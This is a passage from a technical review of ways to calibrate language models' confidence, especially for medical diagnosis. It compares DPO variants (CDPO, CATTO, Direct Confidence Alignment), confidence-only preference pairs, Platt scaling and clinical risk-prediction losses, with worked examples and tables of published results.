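Medical developers normally do domain training first and DPO second, so the loss that tends to bring confidence close to accuracy comes before the loss that sharpens confidence. Fine-tuning after DPO reverses this order. Xie and colleagues' successful SFT run also started from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

A medical developer could hold back a few thousand labelled questions from the original SFT and train on them briefly after DPO. The questions should be new to the model, because if it has already memorised the answers, its loss on them is close to zero and there are no confident errors to correct.

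It is uncertain how well this would work. The study included MedMCQA questions but did not report a separate score for them, and none of its models had been through medical SFT. It also measured confidence only in answer letters, so the result may not apply to a diagnosis in free text. Another round of SFT could also weaken behaviour learned through DPO, such as not mentioning earlier scans in a radiology report.

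Temperature scaling avoids that last risk because it doesn't change the model's weights. It may also be more competitive than it appears in the table. Luo and colleagues used it without labelled answers to reduce the ECE of Tulu 3's DPO version to 0.054 on MedMCQA.

### CDPO: preference pairs with confidence scores

Fine-tuning on answer letters changes token probabilities, but a doctor using a chat model sees only its stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the rewards used for preference training cause overconfidence. They took almost 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models, and added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer.

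ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, strongly favoured answers with high confidence scores. When Leng and colleagues gave it two copies of the same bad answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other 0 to 3, it rated the high-confidence copy higher 87% of the time. When they gave the better answer the low score and the worse answer the high one, it rated the better answer higher only 41% of the time, compared with 92% without scores.

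They ran the same test on Tulu 2, an earlier model trained with DPO. A DPO model can rank answers by how much their probability has grown since SFT. Tulu 2 ranked the confident copy of a bad answer higher 59% of the time, so its bias was much weaker than ArmoRM's. This suggests that DPO had made high confidence scores somewhat more probable relative to low ones. On CommonsenseQA, the SFT version's stated confidence also varied more than the DPO version's, which was mostly high.

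Medical developers could introduce the same bias into their preference pairs if they use a reward model to choose the preferred answers.

Calibrated DPO (CDPO) keeps the standard loss and adds two comparisons in which the answer stays the same and only the score changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + w\big(\log\sigma\big(r(y_w, \text{high}) - r(y_w, \text{low})\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(y_l, \text{low}) - r(y_l, \text{high})\big)\big)\Big]$$

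Here $r(y) = \beta \log \rho(y)$ is the implicit reward, and $w$ sets the weight of the new comparisons. If the preferred answer is aortic dissection and the rejected one is pulmonary embolism, the loss favours "dissection, confidence 9" over "dissection, confidence 2", and "embolism, confidence 2" over "embolism, confidence 9".

The new comparisons teach the model when to give a high or low score, but not which number matches its accuracy. If the scores run from 7 to 10 and from 0 to 3, as in the RewardBench test, no pair teaches the model to say 5. Training on these comparisons can also sharpen the scores. Suppose the model cannot tell certain answers apart, and 60% of them are preferred. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a high score against a low one by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. The model would then almost always give a high score to answers that are good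 only 60% of the time. Shorter training would have a weaker effect.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested CDPO on a Mistral-7B model already trained with SFT and DPO. As a control, they continued standard DPO on another copy, using the same extra data without the confidence comparisons. The table averages six tests with equal weight. The model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

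| Training | ECE, direct | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.396 | 0.342 | 0.550 | 0.570 | 55.2% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.395 | 0.329 | 0.553 | 0.564 | 55.7% | 63.9% |
| The same, then more DPO | 0.325 | 0.241 | 0.541 | 0.609 | 56.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, then CDPO | 0.264 | 0.184 | 0.609 | 0.657 | 56.4% | 65.3% |

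CDPO cut ECE by 13 to 15 points compared with the original DPO model, with no loss of accuracy. The control also achieved more than half of that reduction. The confidence comparisons account for the remaining 6 points and a higher AUROC. The original DPO stage hardly changed average ECE, so this model's overconfidence did not come mainly from DPO.

Results varied between tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, CDPO had a higher ECE than the control (0.097 compared with 0.015 for direct answers) but a much better AUROC. The control's ECE was already almost perfect, so CDPO may have lowered the model's stated confidence too far, though ECE alone cannot confirm this.

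The only test with medical content combines four MMLU subjects: professional medicine, law, accounting and psychology. The preprint gives no separate result for medicine. With direct answers, ECE fell by 40%, from 0.432 to 0.257, although Leng and colleagues state a reduction of more than 50% for this test. Accuracy stayed at about 50%. AUROC was only 0.545, so the stated confidence scores would have been of little use for finding wrong answers.

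Cal-DPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, pulls each answer's implicit reward towards a fixed value so that the preferred answer does not lose probability along with the rejected one. This calibrates the scale of the reward, not the model's confidence that an answer is correct.

### CATTO: a calibration term for every token

Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add a term for token probabilities to the DPO loss. At each position $t$ in an answer, the model's confidence $c_t$ is the probability of its favourite token. The target $\tilde z_t$ depends on how far the model favours the token that actually appears in the answer:

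$$\tilde z_t = \sigma\big(p_t^{\text{answer}} - p_t^{\text{rival}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\tilde z_t(1-c_t) + (1-\tilde z_t)\,c_t\big]$$

Here $p_t^{\text{answer}}$ is the probability of that token and $p_t^{\text{rival}}$ is the probability of its strongest competitor. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}(y_w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}(y_l)\big)$$

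with λ at 0.1. For the rejected answer, the target is $1 - \tilde z_t$.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on correct answers and reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, then ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the same source. They tested on RewardBench 2, in which the model picks the best of four answers; SNLI and ANLI, which ask whether one sentence follows from another; TL;DR, which asks which of two summaries people preferred; and CommonsenseQA. They also compared a variant that replaces the CATTO term with binary cross-entropy between the confidence and the same target.

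| Test | ECE, SFT | ECE, DPO | ECE, DPO + cross-entropy | ECE, DPO + CATTO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, DPO + CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 65.4% | 64.1% |
| SNLI | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| ANLI | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.225 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| TL;DR | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.260 | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 73.4% | 73.1% |

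Expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.22 to 7.61 points lower with CATTO than with standard DPO. Standard DPO left average ECE at 0.25, the same as after supervised fine-tuning, while accuracy rose by almost 2 points. The change in calibration with standard DPO was mostly negligible on these tests, although Parikh and colleagues write that DPO degrades calibration.

All the ECEs are high, probably because the model reasons before it answers. Once the model has concluded in its reasoning that the answer is B, it gives the letter B a probability of almost 100%, even if the reasoning is wrong. If all the calibration error on CommonsenseQA is overconfidence, mean confidence was about 99% after DPO and 96% with CATTO. A medical model that explains its diagnosis before naming it would have the same problem.

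### What produces CATTO's gains

Parikh and colleagues argue that their loss controls ECE because it reduces the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which ECE can never exceed. The bound is correct, but reducing this difference can make calibration worse, because absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time reduces the difference by raising its confidence from 0.7 to 1, but its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30.

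The appendix recognises this problem and says that absolute error on right-or-wrong outcomes makes predictions "collapse to 0 or 1". Its solution is to replace the outcome with the target $\tilde z$, which can take values in between. This works for the loss $|c - \tilde z|$, which is lowest when the confidence equals the target. But the researchers trained with a different loss, which simplifies to

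$$\tilde z + c\,(1 - 2\tilde z)$$

This loss is linear in $c$. With a target of 0.6, the loss is 0.48 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 at a confidence of 1, so training still favours certainty. One part of the appendix claims that the loss is lowest at $c = \tilde z$, but another derives a constant slope, which rules this out.

The target is also a poor estimate of accuracy. The difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the target lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a loss that pulled confidence to this target would make a model underconfident about answers that are right 95% of the time.

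In the example with two diseases, the CATTO term averages 0.484 if the model assigns disease A its true probability of 0.70, but 0.408 if it assigns A a probability of 1. The term therefore favours overconfidence here, as DPO does, so it probably didn't reduce ECE in the way the theory proposes.

A simpler explanation is that the CATTO models went through less preference training. The timing table lists six passes through the data for DPO and two for CATTO, and CATTO used only 500 pairs. Parikh and colleagues note that CATTO worked best with fewer passes and pairs. Less DPO training sharpens a model's predictions less, with or without an extra term in the loss. The cross-entropy variant also used 500 pairs and achieved about three quarters of CATTO's average improvement over DPO. CATTO's lead over the best alternative on each test was at most 1.24 points, small enough that variation between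 five random seeds could explain it.

The results on unfamiliar data are harder to interpret. When the researchers trained on MMLU and tested on the same five benchmarks, ECE was 1.46 to 10.44 points lower with CATTO than with DPO. The largest difference was on RewardBench 2, where ECE was 0.406 with DPO and 0.302 with CATTO. But the CATTO model was right only 16.8% of the time on that benchmark, where guessing would have scored 25%. On TL;DR, which has two options, it was right 29.6% of the time. Accuracy this far below chance suggests a fault in the models' outputs or the scoring, so the ECEs may be a poor measure of confidence in a considered answer.

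Better evidence for CATTO comes from a test in which each model wrote eight answers to a question and the researchers kept the one with the highest confidence. Compared with using a single answer, this raised the CATTO model's accuracy by 1 to 9 points on all five benchmarks but didn't raise the DPO model's accuracy on any of them. Lowering every confidence would mostly leave the same answer with the highest confidence, so CATTO's confidences seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better.

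The shorter training could also explain this. The appendix proves that the term's gradients are bounded and that training converges, but neither proof identifies the source of the gains. Running standard DPO on the same 500 pairs for two passes would show how much of the improvement comes from the added term.

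## Preference pairs that differ only in stated confidence

Developers can build pairs that teach a model which confidence number matches its accuracy, which CDPO's pairs don't do. Suppose a model reads the notes of the man with chest pain and writes "aortic dissection, confidence 95%", but gets only 60% of similar cases right. The developer copies the answer, changes 95% to 60%, and marks the copy as preferred. If the model got 95% of similar cases right, the developer would prefer the original.

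Both answers contain the same diagnosis, so the loss acts only on the number. If the diagnosis $d$ comes before the stated confidence $c$, the log-probability of the whole answer is

$$\log \pi_\theta(d, c \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(d \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, d)$$

The log-probability of the diagnosis is the same in both answers, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one log-ratio from the other. The pair therefore doesn't directly sharpen the model's preference for one diagnosis over another. Sharpening its preference for one stated confidence can help, because the developer wants the model to write "60%" for every such case.

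### Pairs judged by a single outcome

The developer still has to decide which stated confidence to prefer in each pair. A simple rule is to prefer the higher one when the diagnosis is right and the lower one when it is wrong. The derivation below, which is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies, shows that this rule causes overconfidence.

Suppose a model is right in 70% of a group of cases that it can't tell apart, and the developer compares "100%" with "70%", preferring whichever is closer to the outcome. "100%" is closer when the diagnosis is right and "70%" is closer when it is wrong, so "100%" is preferred in 70% of the pairs. As in the earlier example with two diseases, the average DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.7$, where $m$ is now the difference between the log-ratios of the two numbers. Training to that point multiplies the odds of "100%" against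 "70%" by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 4,800 when β is 0.1. A model that wrote the two numbers equally often after SFT would then almost always write "100%".

If a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 for stating 100%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes that the Brier score favours a model's true belief in expectation. However, a preference pair records only which stated confidence scored better, not by how much. When the diagnosis is right, the squared error of "100%" is 0.09 lower than that of "70%", and when the diagnosis is wrong, it is 0.51 higher. DPO counts each case as one preference, so "100%" wins 70% of the pairs, and using the Brier score to pick the winner of each pair doesn't correct the overconfidence.

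When the preferred response is the one whose stated confidence is closer to the outcome (100% for a right answer, 0% for a wrong one), the higher of any two confidences is preferred exactly as often as the model is right. Training therefore favours 100% wherever the model is right more than half of the time, and 0% wherever it is right less often.

Judging each pair by several answers to the same question can correct this. Suppose the model answers each question ten times, with a 70% chance of being right each time. "100%" is closer than "70%" to the observed share of right answers only if at least nine of the ten are right. That happens 15% of the time, so "70%" is preferred in the other 85% of pairs.

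Repeated sampling fails, however, if the model always gives the same answer. Suppose a group of patients have indistinguishable notes, 70% of them have a dissection, and the model diagnoses dissection every time. All ten samples are right for 70% of the patients and wrong for the others, so the pairs are the same as with one sample. The developer has to measure accuracy over the whole group to get 70%.

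### Direct Confidence Alignment

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs without checking whether the model's answers are correct. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter and a percentage for its confidence. The researchers then copied each reply, replacing the percentage with the token probability of the letter, and treated the copy as preferred and the original as rejected. If a model chose the letter for dissection and stated 95% confidence, but the letter's token probability was 0.60, the preferred copy would state 60%.

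They built 9,348 pairs for each of three general models, using questions from MMLU and from CosmosQA, a reading test based on everyday stories. They tested the models on 4,379 questions from these two sets and from OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which they had not used in training. They replaced the standard DPO loss with IPO, a variant by Azar and colleagues that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed value, so that it can't grow without limit.

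The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and token probability, the rank correlation between them, and accuracy, all averaged over the four tests. The gaps are recalculated from the individual results because two of the published averages are off by half a point.

| Model | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
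|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 48.9 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 52.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 44.5 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 45.8% | 56.3% |

The method worked only for Gemma, and even that success is doubtful. Gemma's stated confidence and token probabilities were mostly between 90% and 100% before training, and neither changed much. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues warn that training may have reinforced this bias towards high numbers. Gemma was about 75% accurate, so it almost certainly remained overconfident, although the study doesn't compare confidence with accuracy.

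The other two models stated much lower confidence after training. Mistral gave 40% to 50% for most questions, and Llama's stated confidence shifted towards the 0–50% range. The researchers call this underconfidence, but they are comparing stated confidence with token probabilities, not with accuracy. Mistral answered 45.5% of questions correctly, so its typical stated confidence was close to its average accuracy, although a nearly constant number is of little use for finding errors.

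Outdated targets may explain the result for Llama. Its token probabilities were mostly between 25% and 50% when the researchers built the pairs, and its stated confidence moved into roughly that range. But its token probabilities rose during training, mostly to between 50% and 100%, so the gap between the two stayed wide. Rebuilding the pairs partway through training might have helped.

Training also lowered Mistral's accuracy by 6.5 points and raised Llama's by 10.5. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in the pairs may reduce accuracy. However, both answers in a pair contain the same letter, so the letter's contribution to the loss cancels. The change is more likely a side effect of adjusting weights that the model also uses to choose its answer. A medical developer would therefore have to test accuracy again, even after training meant to change only the stated confidence.

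Even if the method worked perfectly, the stated confidence would match the model's token probabilities but not necessarily its accuracy. A doctor who read "97%" would know that the model had assigned its diagnosis a probability of 0.97, but not how often such diagnoses were right. If the token probabilities were as overconfident as Tulu 3's after DPO, the stated confidence would be too.

Training a medical model to copy its token probabilities into its stated confidence could still help. Token probability had the higher AUROC in the exam tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, so stated confidence that matched it would be more useful for finding errors. A developer could also apply temperature scaling to the token probabilities before using them in the pairs. The temperature depends on accuracy over many questions, so the targets would reflect how reliable the model is. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues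 did not try this scaling.

### Confidence scores for individual sentences and claims

A long answer needs more than one confidence score. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The model first wrote factual descriptions of people, places and other subjects. GPT-4o then compared each sentence with search results and scored its accuracy. Both answers in a preference pair contained the same sentences, but the preferred answer had GPT-4o's scores and the rejected answer had different scores chosen at random.

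The researchers first trained all the models for one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers. They then gave one copy another epoch of SFT and another copy an epoch of DPO, to separate the effect of DPO from that of extra training. The results below are for scores that the models gave to fixed texts, so differences in the models' own writing can't affect the comparison. The calibration error is a version of ECE for outcomes that can be partly right.

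| Test | Brier score, more SFT | Brier score, DPO | Calibration error, more SFT | Calibration error, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu (varied subjects) | 0.091 | 0.060 | 0.152 | 0.050 |
| Bios (biographies) | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.258 | 0.073 |
| PopQA (people, films, cities) | 0.180 | 0.096 | 0.259 | 0.017 |

This is the best evidence that DPO on pairs that differ only in stated confidence can improve calibration. The training data came from the same collection as WildHallu, but the gains were just as clear on the other two tests.

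The graded scores only partly avoid the single-outcome problem. If a sentence contains four facts and one is wrong, GPT-4o can give it a score between 0 and 10. But if a sentence contains a single fact and the score is always 0 or 10, a response with a stated confidence of 7 can never be the preferred response in a pair, even when the model is right about 70% of such facts. The low calibration errors suggest that enough scores fell between 0 and 10, or that training stopped before the effect became strong.

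Because the rejected scores are chosen at random, 9 and 1 also count as equally bad alternatives to 10. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the DPO model had only partly learned the order of the scale. After one true sentence, its most probable scores were 10, 9, 8 and 7, followed by 11, which is not on the scale.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. They first taught the model this format through SFT and reinforcement learning, then applied DPO, and finally used reinforcement learning to make the claims more accurate.

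The DPO stage sampled four outputs for each of 4,000 prompts and used the one with the worst Brier score as the rejected answer. An automatic checker compared each claim with evidence from a web search. A larger Llama model then produced the preferred answer by rewriting the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them, leaving the claims unchanged. It was instructed to give supported claims scores above 0.8, inconclusive claims about 0.5, and unsupported claims near 0.

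| Test | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench (questions that often cause errors) | Before DPO | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| | After DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Biography | Before DPO | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 |
| | After DPO | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 |

On Biography, DPO greatly reduced the calibration error. If all of that error was overconfidence, mean confidence fell from about 93% to 84% while accuracy rose by 15.5 points. The rise in accuracy is surprising, since the two responses in each pair made the same claims. Liu and Wang conclude that better-aligned confidence also helps a model write accurate text. But they remove claims with confidence below 0.8 from the final answer. If the accuracy figures cover only the remaining claims, some of the gain may come from this filtering.

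On FactBench, ECE hardly changed, and the Brier score worsened although accuracy rose. A constant confidence of 82.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.144, compared with the model's 0.214. Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC, but AUROC doesn't measure whether confidence is too high. When they used reinforcement learning instead of DPO for the calibration stage, AUROC was lower, at 0.602, but ECE (0.136) and the Brier score (0.197) were better.

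The single-outcome problem may explain this mixture. Each claim gets one verdict, so if 70% of the claims in a group are true but the model can't tell which, the pairs push its confidence above 0.8 for the true ones and towards 0 for the false ones, and no pair favours 0.7. The 0.5 for inconclusive claims doesn't help, because it reflects what the search found and not how often the model is right. On Biography, about half of the claims were false and the model gave them very high confidence, so even crude corrections could lower its confidence where it was too high. FactBench had fewer false claims to correct. Neither study of long answers included a medical test set.

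### Doubt expressed in words

Doctors often express uncertainty in words, such as "probable" or "cannot exclude". DPO can train models to do this too, although the answers in a pair then differ in more than a number. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ranks first the version of an answer that expresses doubt about claims a fact-checker found to be wrong, for example "I am not sure when this person was born". The original answer, which expresses no doubt, ranks second, and a version that expresses doubt about true claims ranks last.

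With Llama-3-8B, DPO after SFT reduced the average number of false claims in a biography from 11.5 to 4.8. The share of doubts that were justified rose only from 69.7% to 70.9%, so DPO did little to improve the model's choice of what to doubt. Yang and colleagues also found that DPO without SFT did not teach the model to express uncertainty effectively. Developers of medical models would probably need to fine-tune them on examples of suitable wording before using such pairs.

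Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also considered the reader's reaction. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, removed the answer itself from each response, and had a second model decide from the remaining text whether to accept the answer. They ranked responses highest if the answer was right and accepted or wrong and rejected, lower if it was right but rejected, and lowest if it was wrong but accepted. After DPO on these preferences, people accepted 47% fewer of the model's wrong answers and did not reject significantly more of its right ones.

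This result matters for medicine because it measures whether people relied on the model less when it was wrong. But the people were answering trivia questions, and a doctor may react differently to a hedged diagnosis. The method also favours a confident tone whenever an individual answer is right, so with enough training, a model that is right 70% of the time could still learn to sound certain.

### What a clinical version would need

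No published study appears to have trained a clinical model with DPO on pairs that differ only in stated confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained models' stated confidence on medical image questions, and *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* did so for radiology reports, but neither used DPO. Direct Confidence Alignment used some medical questions from MMLU but gives no separate results for them.

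A developer could build clinical pairs as follows:

1. Hold back a set of patient records with confirmed diagnoses from SFT. If the model has already memorised the diagnoses, its accuracy on these records will be too high.
2. Have the model diagnose each patient, and record its stated confidence and token probability.
3. Group similar cases, for example by main symptom, suggested diagnosis and token probability, and calculate the share of right diagnoses in each group.
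4. For each case, prefer the diagnosis with the group's accuracy over the same diagnosis with a higher number, and also over the same diagnosis with a lower one.

Suppose the model diagnoses dissection in 400 patients with similar notes and is right about 240 of them. The preferred statement is then 60% for all 400, including the 160 it misdiagnosed. The lower numbers in the fourth step matter because, if nearly every pair favoured the lower number, the model could reduce the loss by stating low confidence for every patient.

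The groups must be fairly large. With 100 cases and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and with 400 cases it is about 4.5. Ten groups of 400 would need 4,000 cases, about as many as the 4,095 exam pairs that Savage and colleagues used. But the cases would have to come from real patients with reliable final diagnoses, and there would seldom be enough rare emergencies to form a separate group. Merging them with more common conditions could hide the most dangerous overconfidence.

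The developer should also keep the cases that are hard for the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small general model, Gemma 3 4B, to state a confidence derived from ten samples per question. Training failed when a filter removed the low-confidence examples. Without the filter, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.774, but the model in effect used only two values, one high and one low. Graded training targets therefore don't guarantee graded confidence statements, though this study used SFT on a single model, and DPO might behave differently.

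A hospital may not need to train the model for short diagnoses. Once it knows the model's accuracy for each patient group, its software can find a new patient's group and display that group's accuracy beside the diagnosis. Displaying this figure can't change the diagnosis. Training would be more useful for long reports, where each statement needs its own confidence and the software can't easily assign statements to groups.

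## Medical methods that train or adjust confidence without DPO

In a simple form of post-hoc calibration, a hospital replaces a model's confidence with the model's measured accuracy on similar cases. Other medical methods train the confidence itself, using a loss or reward that depends on how far the confidence is from the outcome. DPO is worth using against overconfidence only if it outperforms these methods or matches them with fewer resources.

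### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning

As with ordinary temperature scaling, the developer takes questions with known answers and fits a rule that converts the model's confidence into the share of right answers. Histogram binning divides the confidences into ranges and replaces each one with the share of right answers in its range. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as confidence rises. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

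$$s(c) = \sigma(ac + d)$$

In the earlier example of 100 diagnoses, Platt scaling would give $a = 1.60$ and $d = -0.42$, which lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.75 and leaves 0.65 unchanged.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* tested eight general vision-language models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on 2,012 questions about medical images. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points, when the researchers measured confidence by sampling 20 answers per question.

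Larger models were more accurate in some families but no better calibrated overall. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 56.2% with 2 billion parameters to 65.1% with 32 billion, but its overconfidence stayed at about 30 points. In 15 comparisons within model families, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. Changing the prompt also did little to improve calibration. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning that confident errors would lose points helped consistently. The best prompt, which had the model give three candidate answers with a probability for each, lowered the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions only from 0.419 to 0.356.

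Rescaling the same stated confidences worked much better. These figures are averages for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Open-ended | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

Adaptive calibration error, which puts the same number of predictions in each bin, fell only to about 0.10. Much of the remaining error may be noise, because the researchers tested on one fifth of the data at a time, or about 134 yes-or-no questions. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time would still show an average gap of about 0.11 between confidence and accuracy.

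### Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it stays the same if $s$ always rises with $c$. For example, a model might wrongly diagnose an embolism with confidence 0.95 and correctly diagnose a dissection with confidence 0.65. If Platt scaling changes these to 0.75 and 0.65, a doctor with time to check only the less certain diagnosis would still check the dissection and miss the error.

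Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly, because each flat step in its fitted curve turns different confidences into ties. Temperature scaling, which DACA fits without known answers, can also reorder a few answers when a question has more than two options, because the new confidence depends on the scores of all the options. A developer could change the order more by fitting separate curves for, say, X-rays and brain scans. But a single curve cannot separate answers that all have the same confidence, as Qwen3-VL-32B's did in one test.

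DPO changes the model's weights, so it could improve the ranking, which AUROC measures. A gain in AUROC is therefore the most likely justification for DPO's extra computation over Platt scaling.

Post-hoc methods can also change the ranking if they use a second signal. The researchers behind the overconfidence study added a hallucination score $h$ to the Platt formula:

$$s(c,h) = \sigma(ac + bh + d)$$

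To calculate $h$, they sampled ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, then compared the two sets. A high $h$ suggests that the answer isn't based on the image. With invented weights of $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $d = -1$, the wrong answer, embolism, with an $h$ of 1.5, would get a confidence of 0.59, and the right answer, dissection, with an $h$ of 0.2, would get a higher confidence of 0.68.

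This raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across all eight models and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. Calibration error was about the same as with ordinary Platt scaling, so the method almost entirely improved ranking. The score was a weak guide on yes-or-no questions, where the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" worked better. The method needed only 100 to 200 questions with known answers, but also 20 extra answers for every new question.

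### Risk prediction from hospital notes

*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built calibration into the training of models that predict a patient's risk from a discharge summary. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. The models predicted death within 7 or 30 days of discharge for about 323,000 hospital stays, and three other outcomes for about 142,000.

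They first fine-tuned a small clinical language model, such as BioGPT, on each task. They then froze it, used it to turn each note into a list of numbers, and trained 32 small classifiers on those numbers. The average of the classifiers' outputs is the predicted risk. The loss for this second stage has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}}$$

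The base term is cross-entropy, weighted to make up for the rarity of the outcomes. The individual term compares the model's uncertainty with its error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}} = -0.5\,\big[(1-a)\log u + a\log(1-u)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and $u$ is its uncertainty, which runs from 0 for a predicted risk of 0% or 100% to 1 for a predicted risk of 50%. If the model predicts a 1% risk of death, this term is 0.05 when the patient survives and 1.25 when the patient dies.

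The cohort term moves the predicted risk towards the outcome rate among the 100 or 200 training patients with the most similar notes. It has the most weight when that rate is near 50%.

The table shows the results for BioGPT. AUROC measures how well the predicted risk separates patients with the outcome from those without it. The last column is the Brier score of a model that gives every patient the average risk, calculated here from the share of patients with each outcome.

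| Outcome | AUROC before | AUROC with CURA | Brier before | Brier with CURA | Brier, average risk for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 0.852 | 0.892 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 0.621 | 0.641 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Over a day in intensive care | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.587 | 0.594 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

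CURA improved the Brier score on every task, by 19% to 53%, but predicting the average risk for every patient would have scored better on each one. The class weights are a likely cause, because extra weight on a rare outcome makes a model overestimate its probability, and fewer than 3% of patients had any of these outcomes. Platt scaling might correct much of that error, but Wang and colleagues compared CURA only with an unmodified classifier and two ways of averaging several predictions.

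The individual term also biases low predicted risks downward. For a patient whose true risk is 30%, the base and individual terms without class weights give an average loss of 1.26 if the model predicts 30%, but only 1.10 if it predicts 10%. Class weights push predicted risks up, so some of the improvement may come from the two biases partly cancelling. This would explain why giving the individual term more weight kept lowering the Brier score for death within 7 days, from 0.032 to 0.012.

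Wang and colleagues also counted falsely reassured patients, meaning those who had the outcome although the model predicted a risk below 10% with an uncertainty below 0.1. The uncertainty limit is the stricter condition, because it corresponds to a risk of about 1.3%. CURA had the lowest rate of false reassurance on four of the five tasks, with large reductions for death within 7 and 30 days. The reduction for death within 7 days looks genuine, because CURA also improved the Brier score and the ranking. Raising every patient's predicted risk could also have reduced false reassurance, but it would have worsened the Brier score.

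*OmniMed-Jev* also uses a separate output for decisions, in this case about medical images. The prompt lists the possible answers, and a small added component, trained with cross-entropy, assigns each one a probability. The paper compares this with SFT, which trains the same model on the same images to write the answer as text. A measure of the gap between probabilities and outcomes was 9 to 126 times smaller with the added component in three of four groups of tasks. Balanced accuracy on classification was 68.9%, compared with 64.7% for SFT. The exception was counting blood cells, where SFT did better. The added component learned from more labels per image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output format.

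### A Brier loss for stated confidence

*Just how sure are you?* describes a method for training stated confidence on multiple-choice questions about medical images. The researchers used 4,000 training questions from a collection called OmniMedVQA and prepared four versions of each. They showed either the original image or a black one, and either the original options or a shuffled set with new wrong answers. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. The loss is

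$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Brier}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The Brier term is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. It depends on the size of each error, so it avoids the problem of using a single outcome to judge preference pairs, and the ten answers only make the target less noisy.

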